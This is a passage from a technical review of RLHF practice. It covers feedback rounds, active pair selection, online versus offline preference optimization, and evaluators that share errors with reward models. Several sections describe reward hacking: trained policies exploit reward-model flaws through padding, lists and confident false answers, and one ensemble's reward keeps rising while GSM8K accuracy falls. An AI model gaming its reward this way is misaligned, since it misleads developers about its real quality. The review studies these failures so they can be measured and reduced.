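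Checking the raters' work was harder still, because Scale AI, which supplied the raters, had to assess them while their answers were going into training. By the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model might have been trained on some of that person's choices. The company mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used text from the original model, so raters could tell them from real questions once the policy had changed. Drops in quality often went unnoticed until training was over. When the researchers checked a sample of questions afterward, a rater and a researcher had picked the same answer out of four about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of continuous collection, because the experiments that gathered their data before training used the same fast collection system.

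The team recommended collecting feedback in batches instead. Developers collect one batch, train the reward model on it, leave that model unchanged while they train the policy, and then collect the next batch from the new policy. This gives them time to check the raters and to fix one part of the system at a time, but the policy drifts further from the reward model's training data before the next correction.

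Recent work has made continuous training more stable, at least with simulated raters. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. Their batched version retrained both from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. They report that earlier continuous methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Their training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets 0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse.

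In the experiment, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the human raters. It responds immediately and its standards don't change over time, so the experiment addresses the instability of continuous training but not the quality-control problems of 2019.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that updates the reward model at every training step, using groups of the policy's latest answers and no new human labels. This may help the reward model stay accurate as the policy changes. But if the policy develops a habit that people would dislike, the update includes no new human judgments that could reveal it.

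### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Two answers from the latest policy don't always make a useful pair. For example, the policy that learned to apologize in every answer would produce pairs in which both answers apologize, so the rater's choice wouldn't show whether apologies are good. To find out, the developers would need to pair one of these answers with one that doesn't apologize, perhaps from an earlier policy.

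Anthropic collected comparisons from several policy snapshots at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. This was meant to keep the answers varied as reinforcement learning narrowed the range of each policy's answers, and it also showed which snapshots people preferred. Wolf and colleagues consider it unnecessary to sample from all the old policies again, since pooling already retains the earlier comparisons. However, pooling doesn't provide direct comparisons between old and new answers.

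Developers can also choose pairs of answers that the reward model is unsure about, which is a form of active learning. Asghari and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence for this approach. They added 100 small output networks to their reward model, each starting from different random values, which increased its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Every network predicted the probability that one answer in each pair would beat the other, and the system selected the pair whose predictions varied most across the networks.

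The variation between networks matters more than how close their average prediction is to 50%. If half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is 50%, and a rater's choice would help settle the disagreement. Another comparison would provide little information if every network predicts 50%, because they all predict that raters would be split. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

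With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from continuous training rather than from choosing better pairs. The predicted thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons extrapolates far beyond the data. The same simulated rater supplied the training labels and judged the final policies on held-out prompts, so the test couldn't show whether real people would agree.

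Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that uncertain pairs can be a poor choice for training a policy directly. They selected pairs from answers by 30 open models, had an LLM judge label them, and used the results to train a policy with DPO and a separate reward model. The table shows the gains on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy's gains are averages over four benchmarks.

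| How they chose each pair | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Likely best answer against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The researchers treat differences of less than 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, uncertain pairs clearly hurt the policy and made no reliable difference to the reward model. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better, probably because they give DPO a good answer to imitate and a clearly worse one to avoid. More than half of the policy's advantage over random selection came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge.

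Pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality may be less useful for correcting an error that the policy is already exploiting. A padded summary will usually beat a terrible one, and the reward model learns nothing about padding from that result. Comparing a padded summary with a concise one would be more informative, though raters might find it harder. The best pairs therefore depend on whether the developers want to train a policy directly or repair a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves that one selection method needs close to the minimum number of labels under certain conditions, but the guarantee applies to learning the reward model, not the policy trained against it.

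Active selection may also add little when the latest policy writes all the answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection had little or no benefit over random selection in DPO with repeated sampling from the current policy, though it tested only one active selection method and models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this result to the policy's answers already being varied enough to be informative, and to modern models starting with much of the necessary knowledge. Random selection is therefore a sensible default unless a more complicated method beats it in a test with real raters. Even developers who select pairs actively should keep a random sample for testing, because a reward model's accuracy on pairs chosen for their difficulty doesn't represent its overall accuracy.

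Developers can also reserve human labels for pairs that an LLM judge probably got wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset and trained a reward model on its choices. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. Where the two disagreed, the reward model had learned the opposite preference from similar pairs, so GPT-4o's label was more likely to be wrong. Human annotators relabeled many of these pairs. The researchers then trained the next reward model on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the GPT-4o labels that looked most reliable.

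On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, people labeled 6% of the pairs. The reward model agreed with human choices 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone. Raters usually agree with each other less often than 89.6%, so the human labels in this test were probably unusually consistent. Another LLM judge preferred a policy trained with the resulting labels over the supervised model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% when the researchers used the same number of human labels on random pairs. Collecting the human labels over several iterations instead of all at once improved the reward model's accuracy by up to 4.2 points. Using more iterations with smaller batches brought no clear benefit, so the researchers recommend about two iterations.

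This experiment used the same answers throughout, so it doesn't test whether the method works under distribution shift. Developers could still use it to label new answers more cheaply in each round. A greater risk is that the LLM judge consistently makes the same mistake. If GPT-4o always rated the longer answer higher, the reward model would learn to do so too, and the two would agree on exactly the pairs that needed a human label. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a few of the labels that look most reliable, but the checked labels make up less than 0.1% of the data.

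## Evidence on whether further rounds help

A second round of feedback usually changes several things at once. Developers retrain on the latest policy's answers, but they also have more comparisons than before and often better training settings. Any of these changes could explain why the new policy beats the old one, and the right next step depends on which one does. If the improvement came from the fresh answers, developers should keep running rounds. If it came from the larger number of comparisons, they could have labeled more of the starting policy's answers in a single round. If it came from better settings, they could have skipped the new comparisons.

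A fair test of whether fresh answers help should train two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, changing only which model wrote the answers. It should also repeat each training run, because two runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality. This quickly becomes expensive with human raters, so most experiments meet only some of these conditions.

### Fresh and old comparisons in equal numbers

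Ziegler and colleagues kept the number of labels equal when they tested continuous collection in 2019. They trained two summarizers with 60,000 labels each. For one, raters kept labeling the policy's own answers as it trained. For the other, they labeled only the original model's answers. Three raters then compared the two models' summaries of each of 1,024 test texts, and the summary that most of them chose won. The policy with fresh labels won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its table of results.)

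With 1,024 texts the margin of error is about 3 points, so the choice of texts can't explain these results. Luck in training might explain part of them. In the same study, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, and it beat one trained with 15,000 on only 47% of news articles. Extra labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs can probably move a win rate by around 10 points. A lead of 14 or 15 points is larger than that, and it appeared on both tasks, but each result still rests on a single pair of runs.

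On ROUGE, a word-overlap score, the policy with fresh labels led by 3 points for news but only about 0.1 points on Reddit. The researchers thought the news lead might be mostly noise, warning that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human raters is expensive. The case for fresh labels in this study therefore depends on the raters' judgments. These raters came from the same company as the people who had labeled the training data, and they tended to favor summaries that copied whole sentences.

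Fresh labels made no difference on two style tasks, in which the policy continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way. With 5,000 labels each, the policy with fresh labels won 50% of comparisons on the cheerful task and 52% on the descriptive one. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data, and 20,000 labels worked hardly better than 5,000. The policies also may not have changed enough to need fresh comparisons. The researchers held the KL divergence to 10 nats for the cheerful policy and 6 for the descriptive one, which kept both fairly close to the model whose answers the raters had compared.

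Anthropic's 2022 project produced a similar result for a general assistant. Crowdworkers clearly preferred its policy from later rounds to one trained on the original comparisons alone. However, the later policy had about 20% more data, and Anthropic had also improved its training settings, including the length of text that the reward model could process. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained only for helpfulness. The reward model for one policy was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The reward model for the other was trained on the same number, split evenly between those early answers, answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, and answers from policies trained in later rounds. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from both runs and clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

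This rules out the size of the dataset and the training settings as explanations, but some uncertainty remains. Each policy was trained mostly on prompts from its own reward model's comparisons, so the two runs also differed in their prompts. Anthropic also compared only one run of each kind. A third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needs a reward model but no reinforcement learning. If those answers accounted for most of the improvement, developers could get much of the benefit of a further round by sampling many answers from an existing policy and sending the highest-scoring ones to raters.

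Simulated raters make such tests much cheaper. Asghari and colleagues used one to compare a single round of feedback with several rounds at equal label counts, up to 200,000. In the single round, the starting policy wrote every answer. The version with several rounds retrained the policy and the reward model every 25,600 comparisons, for about eight rounds in total, and did much better on held-out prompts. Both versions used the same formula to update the policy and restarted from the same model, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of fresh answers, although the rater was simulated.

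The further gain from updating after every 64 comparisons is harder to interpret. The continuously updated policy received the small bonus that prevents collapse, and it learned partly from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 sampled answers, while the batched policy learned from random pairs. Some of the continuously updated policy's advantage may come from these better training settings. The researchers also tuned each method separately by trial and error, so the results depend on whether they put as much effort into tuning the simple methods as their own.

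### Four rounds with simulated raters

Wolf and colleagues tracked overoptimization over four rounds of training. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO on different prompts. Every 300 steps, they tested the policy on 2,000 prompts not used to train either model. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

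The KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.0001), so the policies could move far from their starting point, which made the effects of overoptimization easy to see. In the first round, the average gold score rose, then fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model still had positive scores at that distance, however the researchers had combined the data. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but the improvements became smaller and had begun to level off after three rounds.

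The reward model could have improved because its data were fresher or because it had more data. One version of the experiment helps separate these explanations by training each new reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so the fourth had no more training data than the first. The resulting policy was still much better than the one from round one. Training on 1,000 comparisons drawn from all the rounds did slightly better still. Since the number of training examples stayed the same, the fresher answers must have helped, although the newest-data version had only four seeds.

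This doesn't show that four rounds are the best use of a fixed budget. The fourth round depended on all 4,000 labels the researchers had collected, even if the last reward model was trained on only 1,000 of them, because the earlier labels had been used to train the policies that generated the new answers. A direct test would compare four rounds of 1,000 labels with one round of 4,000 labels on the starting policy's answers. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the advantage of pooling came from having four times as much data.

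Combining reward models at first worked less well than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the parameters clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a lot, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the data.

Further rounds could also fail when the researchers continued from the last policy instead of restarting. That policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, probably because prolonged training had narrowed its range of answers. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though restarted policies kept improving with data sampled in the same way. Starting partway between the old starting point and the trained policy produced steady gains on average, but the runs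 that had overoptimized most did not recover.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training the most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions of the two models' scores. They rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. In every round, the discrepancy fell at first, then rose once the policy had moved far enough, and the rise was especially fast in round one. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds, whichever options the researchers chose.

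It isn't clear that more rounds would remove the rest. Ideally the process would reach a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when developers train a policy against it and then retrain it on that policy's answers. In symbols, if D(φ) is the data produced by a policy trained against a reward model with parameters φ, a stable reward model satisfies

φ = the parameters that minimize the average loss on D(φ).

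A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and small changes in φ cause only small changes in D(φ). Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks the condition on D(φ). The formula for the optimal policy shows why, since with β at 0.0001, raising one answer's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. A real training run stops far short of that optimum, but a small correction to the reward model can still change the policy's answers a lot.

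The experiment used a very small policy, and its simulated rater also judged the results. Real raters disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so a reward model would probably learn less from 1,000 human labels than from 1,000 simulated ones. With human labels, the leveling off might therefore come after the third round. Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, the simulation can't show the effect of flaws that raters overlook.

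### Why later rounds add less

Simple arithmetic predicts some leveling off. In their summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If developers add equally large batches and pool them, round k increases the data by a factor of k/(k − 1), so it should raise accuracy by

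1.1 × log₂(k / (k − 1)) percentage points.

| Round | Expected gain in accuracy from the added data |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 0.5 points |
| 8 | 0.2 points |

The formula accounts only for the amount of data. A new comparison may be worth more than an old one if it corrects a reward model error that the policy is exploiting, and a small gain in average accuracy can matter a lot if it comes from correcting such errors. Still, the formula shows that even a process that works well will seem to slow down after a few rounds. By then, developers may also have cheaper ways to improve the reward model, since doubling its size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

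Comparisons also get harder in later rounds. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling, and 67% of pairs from the later policies. If 74% of raters prefer the better answer in an early pair and 67% do in a later one, developers need about 2.3 times as many votes on the later pair to be equally confident about which answer is better.

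Meta recorded the same trend while training Llama 2, its 2023 open model. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and asked raters how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. As the model improved, the share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where one answer was rated significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those rated negligibly better or unsure.

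A reward model's measured accuracy can fall between rounds, even if the model hasn't changed, when the new batch has a larger share of near-ties. Meta's figures imply an accuracy of 67.7% on a batch with equal numbers of clear differences and near-ties, and 61.2% if near-ties made up three quarters of the batch. Developers can check whether a reward model is improving by testing the old and new versions on the same pairs, or by reporting results separately for clear and close choices.

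When two answers are nearly tied, both may be good, with little left to gain. But both may also contain the same flaw, or differ in a way that raters can't see without checking the facts, so near-ties are not always a reason to stop collecting feedback. Meta kept collecting comparisons, and its last batch was larger than the first six combined. Its reward models' accuracy was still rising with more data at the end.

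### Rounds in larger projects

Large projects show what happens over many rounds with real raters, but they rarely change one thing at a time. Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2 with human feedback. Its own reward models rated the third and later versions above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4 as a less partial judge, the final version had a smaller lead but still won more than 60% of the time. The later versions used far more comparisons than the early ones, and the training method also changed. Meta first fine-tuned on the best of several sampled answers and added PPO only at the end. The model clearly improved over the rounds, but we can't say how much of the improvement required fresh answers.

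One setback in that project suggests, as the simulations do, that old data is worth keeping. Meta trained the third version only on answers sampled from the second, and the model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. For later versions Meta added the best answers from all the earlier ones, and it says this solved the problem. Meta noticed the decline by reading the model's output, and an overall win rate might easily not have shown it.

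Meta ran six rounds of training with human feedback for Llama 3 in 2024. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but ran DPO mainly on the newest batches, whose answers were closest to what the current policy would write. To deal with the growing number of close choices, it left near-ties out of training, made the prompts harder as the model improved, and had raters edit some of the preferred answers. Editing gives the model a better answer to learn from than either original, which is useful when both are mediocre.

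Meta found that a round of training its largest Llama 3 model on the model's own coding answers did not help and could even make it worse. Meta then ran each solution through automatic checks and tests, and gave the model the error messages so that it could try again. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The checks added information missing from the model's answers alone, namely which ones were wrong.

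In 2022, Google DeepMind used two rounds of human feedback to train agents that follow instructions in a simulated playhouse. The task was to build towers of various kinds. People judged the agent better after each round, and after the second it scored higher than human players. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes for the first round and added 66,000 for the second, so here too the second round used more data as well as newer data.

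*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed public record of gains from one version to the next. It covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team collected recent conversations, had annotators compare answers, retrained the reward models and trained a new policy.

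Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators compared each version with the previous one and preferred the newer one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. These small gains added up, raising the model's win rate against GPT-4o from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, version 7 would therefore beat version 3 about 59% of the time. If the four updates contributed equally, each version would beat the previous one about 52% of the time, which is consistent with the direct comparisons.

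The reward model predicted higher win rates, from 53.6% to 57.6% over the previous version. If every update had achieved even the lowest of these rates, version 7 should have beaten GPT-4o about 52% of the time. A developer who tracked progress by adding up these predictions would have believed that the model had overtaken GPT-4o when annotators still preferred GPT-4o.

After the launch, Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week while a control group kept the current one. It measured how regularly people used the characters (engagement breadth) and how much those who used them did so (engagement depth). Seven of the eight versions improved on the one before. The table shows two of the most successful versions and the one that failed.

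| Version | Change in engagement breadth | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

The reward model had scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, while successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, however, version 12 won only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy too far toward responses that the reward model scored highly on user conversations. Their test conversations were separate from the training data but came from the same source, so they didn't expose the problem. Since then, the team has treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%.

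The gains in this record don't shrink steadily, since version 14 produced one of the largest. But the team changed much more than the comparisons. It added features such as image generation, revised the questions it asked annotators, and switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after it raised engagement in a user test. Because users were randomly assigned, the measured difference between one version and the next is reliable, but it doesn't show which change caused it. Engagement is also a measure of the product's success, and people may chat longer because they enjoy the conversation or because they find it hard to stop.

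### Online and offline preference optimization

Researchers also debate whether a policy should learn from its own latest answers (online training) or from a fixed dataset (offline training). This debate is only partly about further rounds, because "online" has two meanings. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses it for methods that keep collecting new preference data and updating the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses it for ordinary PPO, in which the policy writes fresh answers but a fixed reward model scores them. Only the first kind counts as a further round of human feedback, and only if people supply the new preferences.

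| Training method | Answers the policy learns from | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Old, often from other models | Old comparisons |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | Fresh | A reward model trained on old comparisons |
| Online DPO with an LLM judge | Fresh | New judgments from a model |
| A further round of human feedback | Fresh | New judgments from people |

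In theory, DPO and PPO with a reward model produce the same policy from the same comparisons, but *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that several studies found PPO usually does better, although DPO has sometimes won. The paper attributes the gap to fixed datasets that lack variety, which leave a DPO policy poorly trained for answers unlike those in the data. This suggests that training a policy on its own answers is useful even without new labels. A better result from PPO than from DPO isn't evidence that another round of human feedback would help, because both methods may have used the same old comparisons.

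Some papers still defend offline training. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online learning may often produce better results but argues that offline methods deserve more work, especially those that go beyond the original DPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO works no matter how the answers were generated, so a developer can use answers from a different model. But it also warns that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

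Cost is another reason to avoid fully online training, which can require a rater or a reward model to judge answers throughout the run. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers generate a batch of answers from the current policy, have them judged, and mix them with older data before training starts or resumes. When people do the judging, this is the batched collection that Ziegler and colleagues recommended in 2019.

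The strongest results against online methods come from both large projects and small experiments. Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better, particularly at following instructions. But Meta ran DPO on comparisons from its latest models, so this result is evidence for using a simpler algorithm than PPO, but not for using old data. The 2019 style tasks are a better example of fresh labels failing to help, since the two policies had equal numbers of labels and differed mainly in which model's answers the raters saw.

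Fresh comparisons may also be of limited use without a reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried updating their policy directly from new comparisons, as online DPO does. Their best attempt beat a single round of ordinary RLHF by some margin but fell well short of their method with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model can score many answers the rater never saw, so each label influences more of the training.

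A more basic objection is that preference training may gain little from more data of any kind. Asghari and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues, who found in 2024 that then-current RLHF methods improved only slightly with much more preference data. In Asghari and colleagues' own simulation, the single-round version also improved slowly as labels were added, while their best method improved much faster. They conclude that the training method limited the gains and that better methods can still make good use of more feedback.

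## Automated evaluators that share errors with the reward model

Many experiments on feedback rounds used a model to judge the final policies, and in some the same model had also supplied the training preferences. Automated evaluators are fast and cheap, but one that has the same flaws as the reward model will make a policy look better than it is. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates.
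2. The evaluator overrates some of the same things.
3. So the evaluator overstates the gain from training.

Suppose training lowers the true quality of a policy's summaries by 0.2 points and adds 2 units of padding. An evaluator that wrongly adds b points for each unit of padding, but is otherwise accurate, will report a change of −0.2 + 2b points.

| Evaluator | Credit per unit of padding | Reported change | Implied win rate over the old policy |
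|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model itself | 0.5 | +0.8 | 69% |
| An evaluator with half its bias | 0.25 | +0.3 | 57% |
| An unbiased evaluator | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |

The win rates come from the Bradley-Terry formula. Even a small shared bias can mislead, because any evaluator with a bias above 0.1 points per unit, a fifth of the reward model's, will show an improvement.

### Testing the premises

Policies move toward what the reward model overrates, sometimes much further than the raters' choices would suggest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. With three of five reward models, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists after reinforcement learning.

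The more similar an evaluator is to the reward model, the more likely it is to overrate the same things. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons, producing 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, others from the same pretrained copy rated its choice higher than those from different copies did. Some of a reward model's errors therefore come from pretraining, and changing only the pretraining seed removes part of the overlap in errors.

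The same study compared two evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, and the other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Their ratings mostly agreed, but PaLM 2's showed more cases in which further training made the policy worse. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data can overestimate a policy's performance.

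The conclusion doesn't always hold, because an evaluator's other errors may cancel the shared one. An evaluator that overrates lists but underrates long answers could even understate the gain. We can infer the likely direction of the error from this argument, but we have to measure its size.

Training lightly reduces the evaluator's error but may not make it harmless. Stopping halfway in the example above, with quality down by 0.1 and 1 unit of padding, would halve the error, but the evaluator with half the bias would still report a gain of 0.15. The shared error matters less if the early part of training brings real improvement, as it does on the overoptimization curve. If quality first rises by 0.5 while padding grows by 0.2 units, the same evaluator reports a gain of 0.55, which is close to the truth.

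Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit for best-of-n sampling with K candidate answers. If the errors in the score have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score overstates the winner's quality on average by at most

√(2v ln K),

where v measures the spread of the errors, leaving aside any constant error that affects every answer to a prompt equally. Going from 16 to 256 candidates raises this ceiling by only 41%. However, the ceiling for 4 candidates is already half of that for 256, so light selection leaves room for a sizeable error. The formula gives a maximum, and the actual overstatement may be much smaller.

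### Evaluators ranked by independence

The table orders four kinds of evaluator from least to most independent of the reward model.

| Evaluator | What it may share with the reward model | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward model | Everything | Failure to generalize to new prompts |
| A reward model trained on other comparisons | The pretrained model, the raters and their instructions | Errors that come from one set of comparisons |
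| An LLM judge from another family | Pretraining text and common tastes in style | Habits specific to the reward model's family or data |
| A checkable outcome | Very little, if the check is sound | Wrong answers, however convincing they look |

The order can change with the project. For example, if an LLM judge from another family supplied the training preferences, its errors are already in the reward model, and a second reward model trained on human choices would be more independent than that judge. A checkable outcome also covers only part of what users want.

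### A second reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model (the training model) and scored the answers with the other (the test model). The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training model's scores rose above the test model's, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust.

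The training and test models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose both wrongly add 0.4 points per unit of padding, and the training model adds another 0.1 because of chance patterns in its half of the data. With 2 units of padding, their scores differ by only 0.2, but the test model overstates quality by 0.8. Bai and colleagues warn that their experiment is not conclusive because the two models may fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both started from models pretrained on the same data, so the test may understate the problem. Bai and colleagues also limited answers to 32 tokens in this experiment, which left little room for padding.

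Another of the team's tests shows an error that splitting the data might not catch. Anthropic researchers wrote two answers for an example about US presidential elections. In one, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. The other was presented as the result of such a search and gave the number of electors as 270 (there are 538). The reward models strongly preferred the false answer. Because researchers wrote the answers, the pair may have been unlike anything in the training comparisons, but a simple fact check would have caught the error.

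Some gaps between a reward model's scores and people's preferences come from differences in the conversations being judged, rather than from errors in the reward model. Anthropic's reward model scores on held-out prompts predicted larger gains than crowdworkers' choices showed, but a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared when Bai and colleagues applied the same reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations. On the held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had started, whereas the models under test wrote all the replies to the crowdworkers.

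While developing Llama 2, Meta worried that its reward models might drift away from human preferences, so it also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on a range of open-source preference datasets. Meta saw no divergence and suggested that updating the reward models in each round may have helped prevent it. This is useful evidence against errors specific to the comparisons Meta collected itself. But Meta also trained its main reward models on open-source datasets, so the models may have learned from some of the same comparisons.

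People rated Llama 2 less favorably than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 put the final version's win rate against ChatGPT above 60%. In a separate evaluation, people preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and declared a tie on 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% if each tie counts as half a win. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the difference is not purely GPT-4's error.

### Why ensembles reduce reward hacking without ending it

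An ensemble of reward models or judges reduces only the errors that differ between its members. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If judges' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five judges cuts the error variance to 20% of one judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges cut it to 60%, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four.

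*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for training. If the errors of n reward models average out to zero, the gap in quality between a policy trained on their combined score and one trained on the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to the one that the biased reward would produce.

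Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They used different reward models to select summaries, then had a larger reward model compare these with the supervised model's summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons on average. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models built from the same pretrained copy, and to 90% with an ensemble of five built from different copies. PaLM 2 also preferred answers chosen by ensembles to those chosen by single reward models.

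But some errors remained in every ensemble. A policy trained against an ensemble still wrote lists about half the time, and its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same direction once the policy's answers are far from the training comparisons.

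*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which checking a policy's answers exposed an error shared by a whole ensemble of evaluators. The researchers rewarded the policy with the combined judgments of several language models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

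Looking for disagreement between judges doesn't solve the problem either. If every judge gives an extra point to lists, their scores are exactly what accurate judges would give if lists really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no analysis of scores alone can identify an error that all the judges share, so developers need outside evidence or further assumptions.

A single stronger judge provides only limited outside evidence because it makes its own mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can separate the shared error from these mistakes, provided the two measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Such measures are hard to find for open-ended tasks. When Afrin and Shihab tried two learned judges from different families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended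 prompts. A statistical guarantee based on 80 pairs of answers to math problems was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight one would require about 100,000 pairs.

Their test on math problems also checks judges' choices against correct answers. A small model wrote 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 problems. Averaging five judges' scores led to a correct choice on 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. On average, using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly improved on a plain average. The small model rarely solved a problem, so judges might do better with candidates from a stronger model.

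### LLM judges and related models

LLM judges tend to favor longer answers. The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark adjusts for length, but not for a judge's other preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for favoritism toward a judge's own answers by comparing two leaderboards. A preview version of GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it was the judge, than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. A one-place difference for one model is weak evidence, especially since the leaderboards use different prompts.

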